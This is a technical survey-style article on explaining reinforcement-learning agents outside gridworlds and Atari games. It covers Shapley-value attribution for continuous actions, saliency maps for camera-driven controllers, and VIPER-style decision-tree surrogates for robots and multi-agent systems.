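# Explaining reinforcement-learning agents beyond grid-like games: continuous control, robots and multi-agent systems

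## How learning agents are explained, and what grid-like games make easy

Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is research that tries to make the behaviour of agents trained by reinforcement learning understandable to people. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more of it. The trained agent is usually a neural network, and people can't tell from its parameters why it took a particular action, such as braking or turning. Engineers want explanations so they can find faults, operators so they can judge when to rely on the system, and investigators so they can work out what went wrong after an accident. Interest grew quickly after 2017, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched a programme on explainable AI.

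Researchers developed many of the explanation methods in gridworlds, where an agent moves between the squares of a board, and in Atari video games. A method can depend on convenient features of these games that its inventors never had to mention, and that robots, vehicles and teams of agents may lack.

### The learning problem

A reinforcement-learning problem is usually described as a Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, a transition function gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function returns a number. The policy $\pi$ is the rule that maps the agent's observations to actions. Training aims to find a policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of future rewards, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

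Many explanation methods work on a second quantity, the Q-function, which Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, define as an expected sum of discounted rewards. Written out term by term, with $r_t$ for the reward at the present step, it is

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_t+\gamma\,r_{t+1}+\gamma^{2}\,r_{t+2}+\cdots \;\big|\; s,\,a,\,\pi\,\big].$$

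The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the policy $\pi$ from then on. The state value $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected return if the policy also chooses the first action.

In Lunar Lander, a common practice problem, an agent lands a small spacecraft on a pad. The agent reads the craft's position, speed, tilt and spin, and whether each leg touches the ground. In the usual version it has four commands: do nothing, fire the left engine, fire the main engine, and fire the right engine. Suppose their Q-values at some moment are 20, 35, 80 and 30. The agent fires the main engine, and anyone can see the choice, the alternatives and the margin from these numbers. In a second version, the agent sets its thrust as real numbers, say 0.63 on the main engine and 0.12 to the left. The physics is the same, but there are no longer four Q-values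 to compare.

The two versions also call for different learning algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) takes in the state and outputs the Q-values of all possible actions at once (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025, *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The agent then picks the action with the largest Q-value. Qing and colleagues note that methods of this type work only where actions are discrete and few. For continuous actions, researchers train a network that outputs the action itself, often alongside a second network, the critic, which estimates the Q-value of any single action fed to it. With real-valued thrust, one can therefore still use a critic to estimate the Q-value of a chosen action, but cannot list the Q-values of all possible actions.

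Two extensions matter for robots and teams. First, an agent often receives only an observation, which is a partial view of the state, such as a camera image. Second, several agents may share one environment, and each must then learn while accounting for the behaviour of the others (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). If two landers approach the same pad, the next state depends on the pair of actions $(a_1,a_2)$, while each lander acts on its own local observation, an arrangement called decentralized execution.

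### Six families of explanation

Surveys of explainable reinforcement learning sort its methods differently. Saulières, in a review of more than 250 papers, sorts them first by what they explain (a whole policy, a stretch of behaviour or a single action) and then by how they explain it. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, separate explanations of single actions, explanations based on the training process and explanations of long-term behaviour. Sorting methods by what the person receiving the explanation gets is more useful for seeing what stops working outside games.

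Attribution gives each input a share of the credit for an output. Greydanus and colleagues published a much-copied method in 2018 that blurs one patch of an Atari frame at a time and measures how much the policy's output changes. A map then highlights the patches that change the output most. For the lander, attribution might give vertical speed most of the credit for firing the main engine.

A surrogate policy is a simpler, readable model, typically a decision tree, that researchers train to imitate the agent's original policy. A rule in the tree might be "if low and falling fast, fire the main engine." Milani and colleagues point out that the reader then understands the imitation rather than the original. Some researchers avoid this problem by training a readable policy from the start.

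Behaviour summaries show a few moments or clips, so that an observer does not have to watch hours of play. These are usually chosen by some measure of how critical a state is, meaning how much the choice of action matters there.

Counterfactual explanations describe what would have happened, or what the agent would have done, if something had been different. For example, a lander would have fired its left engine if it had been tilted a little more.

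Reading internal activity means studying the signals inside the network. One tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents this activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. Cheng and colleagues cite 2024 work by Demircan and colleagues that used sparse autoencoders to examine how a language model approximates a form of Q-learning.

Verbal explanations describe the agent's behaviour in sentences that a program either builds from templates or composes freely. Milani and colleagues warn that some of these systems learn from explanations people supplied, and can produce a plausible rationale that is not based on how the agent decided.

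Researchers have focused most on attribution and surrogates. In *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, a systematic review of 189 studies, Bekkemoen (2023) gives yearly tallies that add up to 41 entries for attribution and 34 for surrogates, more than for any other kind.

### What a game supplies for free

**A short list of named actions.** This assumption goes deep enough to appear in the definitions: Bekkemoen introduces the Markov decision process with a *finite* set of actions $A$. Behaviour summaries use it directly. HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir published in 2018 and many later studies extended, scores the importance of a state as

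$$I(s)=\max_{a}Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\min_{a}Q^{\pi}(s,a),$$

which for the moment described above comes to 80 − 20 = 60. VIPER, a method of the same year for extracting decision trees, gives more weight to states where $V^{\pi}(s)-\min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is large. With four commands both formulas are a matter of comparing four numbers. With real-valued thrust each minimum becomes a search over a continuum, and the search is likely to end at some violent action that the agent never tried in training, where the critic's estimate is close to a guess. Chopping the thrust into levels helps the lander, since ten levels on each of two controls make 100 combinations, but the same trick on a robot arm with seven joints makes ten million.

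Surrogates also depend on the list of actions. Milani and colleagues describe the imitation step as classification, with the state as input and the action as label, which doesn't suit a continuous value such as a thrust of 0.63. Counterfactuals require the list to define "a different action". One such method, GANterfactual-RL, groups states by the action the agent takes in them and learns to translate a state from one group into another, so it needs one group per action.

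A large action space can limit explanations even when actions are discrete. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) applied four counterfactual methods to a simulated bike-sharing network with five stations. Each action specifies a source, a destination and a number of bikes up to ten, which gives about 250 combinations. They could still compare the best action with the worst, and used the difference to pick 100 informative states out of 306. But the action space was too large for them to ask why the agent didn't take a particular alternative action, so they accepted any counterfactual state in which the agent would act differently.

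In a gridworld, each step is one move, and a person can ask why the agent made it. A lander that resets its thrust fifty times a second makes fifty choices during a one-second burn, which a pilot would think of as a single action. In *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*, Wells and Bednarz (2021) describe a version of this difficulty, remarking that an explanation of such an agent has to cover a set of related actions, as in "I did A, B and C to avoid a penalty for Z".

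Short time steps affect summaries most. The Q-function assumes that the agent returns to its policy at the next step, so a wrong thrust lasting a fiftieth of a second barely changes the expected return. The gap between the best and worst actions therefore shrinks at nearly every moment of the flight, including the ones that matter. Counterfactual methods have a related problem with distance. RACCER, a family of methods that Gajcin and her co-authors also tested, searches for alternative states only a few actions away from the real one. Five moves on a board can change the situation entirely, while five control steps of the lander last a tenth of a second. These problems are no smaller for the four-command lander than for the continuous version, which shows that time resolution and action type are separate problems, though robots usually have both.

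Explanations are easier to understand when an agent's inputs already mean something to people. People who look at a highlighted region of an Atari frame see a ghost or a paddle, and can at least form a view of why it mattered. Both landers also have inputs with familiar names, such as speed and tilt, as does the bike-sharing agent, whose 38 inputs include bike counts and weather. Camera pixels, motor currents and contact forces in a robot are harder to interpret. Attribution can still assign credit to these inputs, and a surrogate tree can still branch on them, but people can read a rule about one pixel's brightness without understanding what it means. Explanations in words are also difficult because people have no familiar terms for such inputs.

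Even in games, where people can easily read an agent's inputs, explanations are not guaranteed to be right. Atrey and colleagues argued in 2020 that the conclusions people draw from saliency maps, the highlighted images that attribution produces, are highly subjective. Milani and colleagues found that most claims in the papers they surveyed came from researchers who came up with an explanation either before or after looking at a map.

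**A simulator that resets exactly.** Explaining an agent by rewinding it predates the present field. Wells and Bednarz report that in 1994 Johnson explained the decisions of a simulated fighter pilot by returning to the moment of decision, repeatedly altering the situation, and recording what the agent did each time. Counterfactual methods that search through alternative histories still work this way. The bike-sharing simulator could not at first return to an arbitrary intermediate state, so Gajcin and colleagues had to write that function themselves.

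Their results suggest how useful the reset function is. The three RACCER variants, which step the simulator forward from a saved state, produced counterfactuals that always respected the physical limits of the stations. GANterfactual-RL needs no reset because it learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions, and 82% of its counterfactuals were plausible by the same checks. Once trained, it took under a millisecond per explanation, compared with 35 to 191 seconds for the RACCER variants, but training took around 16 hours. Nobody can return a physical robot to an exact earlier state, with the same battery charge and the same grip on the same cup, so explaining a robot this way requires either a simulator that differs from the real world or a method that generates states that may not be physically possible.

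Other families use the reset less obviously. Activation injection, which replaces a network's internal activity in one run with activity recorded in another, is easiest to interpret when the two runs are otherwise identical. The reset also helps studies with human participants. In the user study of *State2Explanation* (2023), every participant played the same eight games of Lunar Lander, with starting positions and initial pushes that varied between games.

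All six families assume a single agent, because they build on a formalism in which the next state depends on the present state and one agent's action. If the second lander is put back over the pad, the Q-value of firing the first lander's main engine depends on what the second lander will do. A moment may be critical only because of the other lander. A counterfactual must also specify whether the other agent repeats its recorded action or reacts to the change. Attribution computed on one lander's local observation may be accurate about that lander but miss the cause of the crash, which that lander could not see.

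### Where researchers have tested their methods

The only direct count of test environments is small and getting old. Wells and Bednarz narrowed 520 search results to 25 studies, all from 2017 to 2019. A study could count in several categories. Sixteen (64%) used video games, five used gridworld navigation, four used robotics, two used networking, two used autonomous vehicles and one used a military setting. The reviewers had expected more studies of autonomous vehicles. Only six studies tried their method in more than one situation, and each stayed within a single domain, for instance by moving from one game to another.

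Bekkemoen's much larger review also says that many studies use toy environments or games, but gives no total. Its appendix lists the environments study by study and shows more variety than that criticism suggests. Of roughly two dozen studies that apply attribution to an already trained agent, ten used Atari games. The others covered tasks including crane control, blood glucose control, drone navigation and robot manipulation. The appendix also lists a real robot learning to avoid collisions and a quadcopter controller that Tylkin and colleagues moved from simulation to hardware. VIPER was first tested on Pong, a pole-balancing task and a simulated running robot.

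A label such as "highway driving" can mean either steering with continuous values or choosing between lanes, and the appendix does not record which. The number of studies with continuous actions is therefore at most the number set outside games, and probably well below it.

The shared tools show the same pattern as the counts. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for comparing explanation methods, has four environments with tabular inputs, and all are games: Dunk City Dynasty (a basketball game), Lunar Lander, Cart Pole and Flappy Bird. Its developers trained agents with DQN, which in practice means they used the version of Lunar Lander with four discrete commands. Good results there don't show how a method would handle a continuous action, such as a thrust of 0.63.

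Most work on counterfactual explanations in reinforcement learning has used simplified environments like gridworlds and Atari games. Gajcin and colleagues, writing in August 2026, state that researchers have so far used only such environments, but there are exceptions. Bekkemoen lists a generative method that Rupprecht and colleagues used in 2020 to pose what-if questions to agents in a driving simulator, and a causal model that Madumal and colleagues tried on StarCraft II and a two-legged walker. There is also at least one counterfactual method built for continuous actions. The record supports Saulières's milder claim that counterfactual methods are under-represented in the field.

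The surveys barely cover explanations for teams of agents, partly because of their selection rules. Milani and colleagues considered only single-agent techniques when selecting 49 papers from 92 candidates, and Bekkemoen excluded studies focused on multi-agent learning, although such work existed at the time. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) reports a test in which seven developers and seven end users received explanations in words, once for driving agents in a simulated town with 150 vehicles and 30 pedestrians, and once for agents on a multi-agent combat map. Fourteen people are too few for firm conclusions about usefulness, but the study did test explanations for multiple agents outside gridworlds, whereas some later methods for explaining teams were tested in gridworlds.

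The same caution applies to robots, because Bekkemoen's search required the phrase "reinforcement learning" or the abbreviation XRL, and much research on robots that explain their behavior uses neither. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026) describe explainable planning, reinforcement learning and robotics as subareas with separate concerns and blind spots, and argue for studying them as one problem. If they are right about the separation, the counts above measure where researchers in explainable reinforcement learning have tested their methods, and understate what others have tried on robots.

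## Which inputs drove a continuous action

Attribution seems the easiest kind of explanation to carry over to continuous control, because an action such as a thrust of 0.63 is a number that can be divided into shares. The difficult parts are choosing which number to divide and deciding what the agent would have done without a given input. Shapley values, a rule of division from game theory, require the user to make both decisions.

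### Dividing the probability of a named move

Lloyd Shapley proposed his rule in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint venture. Imagine that the players join one at a time, and that each receives the amount by which the payoff rises on joining. A player's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all orders of joining. If $F$ is the set of $n$ players and $v(C)$ is the payoff of a group $C$, player $i$ gets

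$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big].$$

To explain an agent, researchers treat the features of its state as the players in a game. A feature joins the game when the policy receives its value as input. In a task with discrete actions, the payoff is the probability that the policy assigns to the action being explained.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a driverless car at a junction where a sign shows a direction (right) and a distance (10 miles). The car always turns right. Without the sign, it would turn left or right with probability 0.5 each, so direction and distance share the credit for raising the probability of a right turn by 0.5. If the car ignores distance, direction gets all the credit. If either reading alone is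 enough to make the car turn right, whichever is added first gets the full 0.5, and averaging over both orders gives each 0.25. The car turns right in both cases, and the credit differs only because of the assumption about what the car does when a reading is missing.

A trained policy has no defined behaviour when a feature is missing, so the explanation method has to assume one. Beechey and colleagues average the policy over the states that match the known features and that the agent actually visits.

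### From a probability to an expected action

When actions are continuous, the probability of choosing exactly 0.63 is generally zero, whatever the policy knows. Every payoff is then zero, and so is every share. Beechey and colleagues therefore switch to a different payoff. They consider a common type of policy in which the network outputs a mean action $\mu(s)$ and the agent draws its action from a bell curve of fixed width around that mean. In what they call the continuous policy game, the payoff is the expected action when the policy knows only the features in $C$:

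$$\tilde{\mu}_s(C)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mu(S)\mid S_C=s_C\big]=\sum_{s'}p^{\pi}(s'\mid s_C)\,\mu(s').$$

Here $p^{\pi}(s'\mid s_C)$ is the probability of finding the agent in state $s'$, given the known features. The shares are in the units of the action. If a pendulum controller applies 3 newton-metres of torque and its average torque is zero, the angle might account for +4 and the angular velocity for −1.

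The Shapley values are the only division that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to $\mu(s)-\tilde{\mu}_s(\emptyset)$, the gap between the expected action with all features known and with none known.
- **Linearity:** if one policy's mean is a weighted average of two others' means, its shares are the same weighted average of their shares.
- **Symmetry:** two features that add equal amounts to every group of the remaining features get equal shares.
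- **Nullity:** a feature that never changes the expected action gets zero.

Nullity is a separate requirement from efficiency, linearity and symmetry, although the 2025 paper describes it as a consequence of them. Splitting the total equally among all features satisfies those three but gives credit to features that contribute nothing.

Because of efficiency, the method explains only departures from the average. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) computed attributions for three agents playing the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. One agent took the same action throughout, and its attributions were negligible. The attributions for a lander that held its thrust constant would all be zero, even if an engineer wanted the constant burn explained.

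Beechey and colleagues give no worked example of the continuous game, because it would require estimating how often the agent visits each region of a continuous space. Engineers had for years computed something closely related by applying SHAP, a popular software package for approximating Shapley values, to a policy's output. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) does this for a neural controller of an industrial compressed-air system. It plots each input's share against the input's value so that engineers can check whether the controller has learned a physically plausible relationship. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the attributions in training, on three continuous-control tasks.

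### Why the critic is the wrong thing to divide

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) showed in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* that attributing the critic's estimate to input features does not measure how those features affect performance. The estimate is convenient to attribute because it is a single number, however many components the action has.

One of their examples is a gridworld where the best move is north in every square. The expected return is 8 from the two lower squares and 9 from the two upper ones. Someone who does not know where the agent is would predict 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the lower row changes the prediction to 8, so the vertical coordinate gets a share of −0.5. The agent goes north and collects 8 whether or not it knows its row, so the coordinate helps an observer predict the return but does not help the agent earn it.

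The opposite error occurs in noughts and crosses. A perfect player facing a perfect opponent always draws, so the predicted return is zero in every position. Every feature therefore gets an attribution of zero, including the two opposing marks that the player must notice to block a line.

They fix this by hiding features from the policy itself in the state being explained, letting it act, and measuring the return it then collects. This version gives zero in the gridworld and credits the opponent's marks. It suits robots less well, because what a controller does in one short step hardly changes the return. A second version hides the feature in every state. This suits control better because it measures how much a sensor contributes to the return over a whole run, but it requires running the controller repeatedly with sensors missing, which for most robots means using a simulator.

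### An average action that the agent never takes

Attributing the mean action has a weakness too, because it can give no credit to an input that changes what the agent does. Suppose a car steers straight on a clear road, but when an obstacle appears ahead, the car steers to −0.5 (left) or +0.5 (right) with equal probability. The mean steering angle is 0 with or without the obstacle, so by the nullity axiom the obstacle's share is zero. This attribution satisfies all four axioms, even though the mean action it explains would drive the car into the obstacle.

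A single bell curve cannot represent this choice, so a policy of the kind Beechey and colleagues define prefers one side in any given state. Some newer robot controllers sample from distributions with several peaks, and they do have the problem. The simpler policies have a milder form of it. For example, a car might always go left when the obstacle is slightly to the right, and right when it is slightly to the left. If the obstacle's position is hidden, the averaged action is again straight ahead. The position then reasonably gets credit for the whole swerve, but the swerve is measured against driving straight ahead, which the car never does near an obstacle.

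Beechey and colleagues make a similar objection to earlier work on discrete actions, where averaging the numbers assigned to moves can give a number that matches no move. In a continuous space every average is a legal action, so the fault is easier to miss.

One solution is to use probabilities again, but of events rather than exact actions. The probability of steering well to the left is zero on a clear road and 0.5 in front of the obstacle. If obstacles are rare, the obstacle gets a share close to 0.5. However, someone has to choose the event beforehand, which wasn't necessary when the actions were a list of named moves.

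### Actions with many components

The payoff in the continuous policy game is a single number, but a robot arm's action is a list of numbers, so the usual solution is to repeat the calculation for each component. With eight features and four components, this gives 32 shares for a single control step. Adding shares across components is rarely meaningful, because a joint movement and a gripper command have different units.

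Shapley values are linear, so a feature's share of any weighted sum of action components is the same weighted sum of its shares of each component. In an arm whose joints all bend in one plane, for example, the gripper's tilt changes by the sum of the joint movements. If a feature adds 0.1 radians at the shoulder and removes 0.1 at the elbow, its share of the change in tilt is zero, even though its shares of the two joint movements are sizeable. An engineer can use this property to convert shares of joint commands into shares of a small hand movement, which is easier to picture. The conversion doesn't work for quantities that are not weighted sums, such as the hand's speed.

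### Sensors that move together

Many Shapley calculations feed a robot's policy states that cannot occur. For example, a state may combine the joint angles of one posture with the hand position of another, even though the joint angles determine where the hand is. The policy was not trained on such states, so its output for them may mean little.

For example, suppose a controller computes $a=2x-y$, where $y$ always copies $x$. Both inputs have mean zero and now equal 1, so the action is 1 and the average action is 0. How much of that difference a method attributes to $x$ and to $y$ depends on what it assumes about an unknown reading.

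| Treatment of the unknown reading | Payoff with only $x$ known | Payoff with only $y$ known | Share of $x$ | Share of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied independently (marginal) | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Conditioned on the data | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x$ known to cause $y$ (causal) | 1 | −1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

In the first row, knowing $x$ leaves $y$ at its mean of zero, so $x$ raises the payoff from 0 to 2 when it joins first. It raises the payoff from −1 to 1 when it joins second, so its average contribution is 2. In the second row, knowing either reading is enough to work out the other, so whichever joins first gets all the credit. In the third row, setting $x$ also sets $y$, but setting $y$ leaves $x$ at its mean.

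All three divisions add up to 1, but they measure different things. The marginal shares describe the formula inside the controller, so they are useful for predicting the effect of a sensor fault. If $y$ were stuck at zero, for example, the action would rise from 1 to 2. The conditional shares describe what information each reading carries. The causal shares describe what happens when something in the world changes $x$ or $y$.

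The choice also affects which controllers receive the same shares. A controller that computes $a=x$ behaves the same as the previous one as long as $y$ copies $x$. Its marginal shares are (1, 0), but its conditional shares are still (0.5, 0.5), so $y$ gets credit although the controller ignores it. Some researchers prefer marginal shares for this reason. Beechey and colleagues prefer conditional shares, arguing that a policy's response to an impossible state cannot be interpreted.

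*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compared the first and third treatments on a physical robot. A small arm had to move a lever from a random starting angle to within 0.025 radians of a random target angle. The policy took eight inputs: three joint angles, the gripper opening, the horizontal and vertical distances from hand to lever, the lever's angle and the target angle. It output three joint movements and a gripper command. The researchers trained the policy in two simulators, ran 15 episodes on the real arm, and analysed three moments in which the arm pushed, grasped and pulled the lever.

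They computed marginal values with KernelSHAP, an approximation of SHAP, and causal values with a modified version that takes a causal order of the features as input. They put the target first, then the joint angles, then the gripper opening and distances, and finally the lever's angle. The causal method generally gave more credit to the joint angles than KernelSHAP did, and less to the distances. During the pull, KernelSHAP gave the two distances over half of the total credit for three of the four outputs.

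Remman and colleagues conclude that causal values can agree better with human intuition, since a controller that moves joints needs to know where they are. The evidence for this is weak. The method favoured joint angles largely because they were placed early in the causal order, and the study had no independent measure of the right answer. At the moment of grasping, the causal method gave the lever's angle the least credit of all eight features, which the researchers call curious. Their software also required two doubtful assumptions: that the target comes first in the order, although it affects no other feature, and that the joint angles influence the gripper opening.

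Any negative gripper output closes the gripper, so −0.1 and −0.9 have the same effect on the arm. The shares still divide up the full output value, including the part that makes no difference.

Grouping coupled readings avoids some of these disputes. Beechey and colleagues suggest using an existing method that gives each group of features one share, mainly so that explanations with thousands of inputs take less computation and are easier to read. In the example above, $x$ and $y$ grouped as a single player get a share of 1 under all three treatments. The engineer no longer learns which of the two sensors mattered, but the result doesn't depend on a disputed assumption.

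### What the calculation costs

An exact calculation needs a payoff for every subset of features, and each payoff is an average over all states. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ subsets, so the lever robot's eight features give 256 subsets and 20 features give about a million. *BXRL* (2026) puts the limit for exact calculation of the performance-based version at about 20 features.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces FastSVERL, which replaces the calculation with two trained networks. The first receives a state with some features masked and predicts the policy's action probabilities. Because it can't distinguish states that share the visible features, it learns to approximate the average of their action probabilities, which is the payoff the method needs. The second network learns to output all the shares at once, so after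 training each explanation takes one pass through it.

They measured the accuracy on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with eight features and 53 states, which is small enough to compute exact values. Over 20 runs, the mean squared error fell below 0.01 for both the payoffs and the shares of expected return. That allows a typical error of up to 0.1, in a game where each wrong guess reduces the return by 1. On larger versions, with up to 36 features and at least 280 billion states, training settled after about 1.2 million updates for the first network and 0.7 million for the second, roughly as many as with 24 features. Those versions are too large to compute exact values, so the runs show that training is feasible but not how accurate the estimates are.

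All these tests used discrete actions. For a continuous action, the first network would learn to predict $\mu(s)$ from the masked state, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\mu(s)-\hat{\mu}(s\mid C)\big|^2 .$$

Beechey and Şimşek expect this adaptation to be straightforward. They see continuous states as the harder problem, because recorded experience covers a high-dimensional space sparsely. Two recorded moments almost never have exactly the same joint angle, so the network has to learn which near-matches to average. No one has yet measured the method's accuracy on a robot.

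### Saliency maps for camera-driven controllers

Images have far too many inputs to calculate Shapley values exactly. Four stacked Atari frames of 84 by 84 pixels contain 28,224 numbers. Qian and colleagues compress them into 16 learned features before computing Shapley values, but those features have no names, so a person learns little from seeing that one of them has a large share. Saliency maps instead show importance on the image itself.

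The blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues, set out in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), makes a blurred copy $A(I)$ of the frame $I$ and mixes it into the original around one point $(i,j)$. A mask $M_{ij}$ is close to 1 at that point and fades to 0 away from it:

$$I'_{ij}=I\odot(1-M_{ij})+A(I)\odot M_{ij},\qquad S(i,j)=\tfrac12\,\big\|\pi(I)-\pi(I'_{ij})\big\|^2 .$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $\pi$ here is the network's raw scores for the actions. The blur removes local detail, such as a small ball, and $S$ is the map's value at that point. The same method can produce a map for the critic, which can differ from the policy map. For one agent in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019), the policy map followed the path the agent was about to take, while the critic's map highlighted possible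 longer-term paths.

For a robot controller, the formula can use torques in place of action scores, but the result is harder to interpret. *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (Levine et al., 2015) describes a controller that turns camera images and joint readings into torques for a seven-joint arm, 20 times a second. Because squaring removes the sign, a patch that adds two newton-metres at the elbow looks the same as one that removes two. Summing over joints hides which joint responded and lets joints with large torques dominate. A separate signed map for each joint would keep this information, but would require seven maps per frame, or 140 a second.

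Continuous control also has no finite list of other actions to compare with the chosen one. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares four methods for agents that output a Q-value for each possible action. One of them, SARFA, needs such a list because it looks for patches that affect the chosen action specifically rather than all actions together. In a game, blurring a patch may also switch the action from left to right, which is easy to recognize as important. A robot arm's torques usually shift a little whichever patch is blurred, and whether a shift matters depends on the arm's posture and on whether the agent corrects it over the next few frames.

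A map of how much each part of the image influenced the action also leaves out the joint readings. If torque depends mostly on those readings, a map rescaled so that its strongest patch is bright will still make the camera look influential.

Some controllers make a discrete choice, which can be explained instead of the continuous action. In *Hierarchical visuomotor control of humanoids* (2018), a high-level network receives images from a simulated humanoid's camera and selects a short fragment of movement, which a lower level carries out. The paper's saliency maps show how strongly each pixel affects the probability of the selected fragment, and they highlight the edges of balls and walls. Each map is about one specific choice, but it doesn't explain the torques within the fragment.

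For robot arms, researchers have mostly used saliency maps as illustrations. *Feature Extractor or Decision Maker* (2024) uses them as qualitative support for its measurements of how much visual encoders contribute to decisions. *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) reports that the maps focus more tightly on the object and gripper when the network is designed to preserve the location of visual features. But in Atari games, tests that changed the highlighted objects undermined several interpretations of such maps. A bright patch on the gripper may mean that the controller uses the image to locate the gripper, or only that blurring the gripper produces an image unlike any in the controller's training data.

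## Replacing the network with a controller people can read

Attribution describes the network's behavior but leaves the network in control. A more drastic approach replaces the network with a controller people can read directly, such as a decision tree or a short formula. Researchers either fit this controller to a trained network or train it from scratch.

### How VIPER copies a policy into a tree

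In a decision tree, each inner node tests one input against a threshold, and each leaf at the bottom gives an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER to fit such a tree to a trained policy. The obvious method is to record the network's states and actions and fit a tree to them. But the tree makes small mistakes, which lead to states the network never visited and for which the tree has no examples. VIPER therefore works in rounds:

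1. Run the current tree (in the first round, the network) and record the states it reaches.
2. Look up the network's action in each of those states, and add the pairs to a growing data set.
3. Draw a training sample from the data set, choosing each state with probability proportional to $V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$.
4. Fit a new tree to the sample.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the best tree.

The weights in step 3 reflect how much return a mistake loses. If the tree takes action $\hat a$ where the network would have acted differently, the loss is $V(s)-Q(s,\hat a)$. Bastani and colleagues prove that these losses, summed over the states the tree visits, equal the gap in return between the network and the tree. VIPER uses the worst possible action in place of $\hat a$, so that the weight depends only on the state. If the Q-values of the lander's best and worst commands differ by 60 at one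 moment and by 2 at another, VIPER samples the first moment thirty times as often.

VIPER needed a decision tree with 769 nodes to get a perfect score in Atari Pong, using the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle instead of pixels. An older method that ignores Q-values needed 7,967 nodes. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't have the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

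Steps 1 and 2 work for any kind of action, but the minimum in step 3 and the action labels in step 4 need a finite list of actions. When a network has no Q-function, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability instead. This substitute would give misleading weights for continuous actions. Suppose a policy draws its thrust, between −1 and 1, from a bell curve of fixed width $\sigma$ around a mean $\mu$. The gap in log-probability between the most and least likely actions is then $(1+|\mu|)^2/(2\sigma^2)$. A state where the mean is full thrust gets four times the weight of one where it is zero, whether or not a mistake there would matter.

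Step 4 is easier to adapt, because a regression tree can learn to predict a number by minimising the squared difference from the network's action. Bastani and colleagues fitted regression trees to two continuous tasks, although *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists VIPER among methods that work only with discrete actions.

### Why a close copy can still fail

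A small squared error does not guarantee that the copy controls the robot. Suppose $x$ is a robot's deviation from its balanced position, and the controller applies a correction $u$ at each step:

$$x_{t+1}=1.2\,x_t+u_t .$$

Without correction, the deviation grows by 20% a step. A network that applies $u=-0.3x$ multiplies it by 0.9 each step, so the robot settles. A copy that applies $u=-0.15x$ multiplies it by 1.05. At $x=0.1$ the two corrections, −0.03 and −0.015, differ by only 0.015, but after 50 steps the network has reduced the deviation to 0.5% of its starting value, while under the copy it has grown more than elevenfold.

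Testing the copy on the network's recorded states would miss most of this. Over those 50 steps, the copy's typical (root-mean-square) error is about 0.005 on the states the network reaches and about 0.076 on the states the copy itself reaches. Step 1 of VIPER is meant to collect the states the copy reaches. Even on those states, the size of the error doesn't determine whether the copy is stable. A copy that applied $u=-0.45x$ would also differ from the network by 0.015 at $x=0.1$, but it would settle faster than the network.

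A controller can have the same problem even when its return is high. Bastani and colleagues trained a network to balance a pole on a cart and extracted a tree from it. Both got the maximum reward of 200, but neither was stable, because the reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height. They then copied a controller from classical control theory into a three-node tree with continuous actions. Using a polynomial approximation of the physics, they proved in 3.9 seconds that this tree returns the system to balance whenever every reading starts within 0.03 of zero.

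### What the readable controllers output

**Trees.** The leaves of an ordinary regression tree output constants. For the system above, a tree with one split might apply −0.1 when $x$ is positive and +0.1 otherwise. If $x$ starts within 0.1 of zero, it stays in that range but never settles, which would appear as jitter on a robot. Extra leaves can reduce the jitter but make the tree longer. A leaf that outputs a linear function of the state can apply $u=-0.3x$ exactly, with one coefficient. Bastani and colleagues used linear leaves in their stable tree.

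In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023) train trees with linear leaves directly by reinforcement learning. Gradient-based training needs gradual changes, but a threshold test switches abruptly. Earlier researchers therefore trained a soft tree, whose nodes weigh all inputs and blend both branches, and hardened it afterwards. If a node gave speed a weight of 0.50 and height 0.45, hardening kept only speed, so the final tree could behave differently from the trained one. Paleja and colleagues harden the tree during training, so they deploy the same tree that earned the rewards. In one of their trees for the continuous lander, each thrust command at a leaf depends on a single reading.

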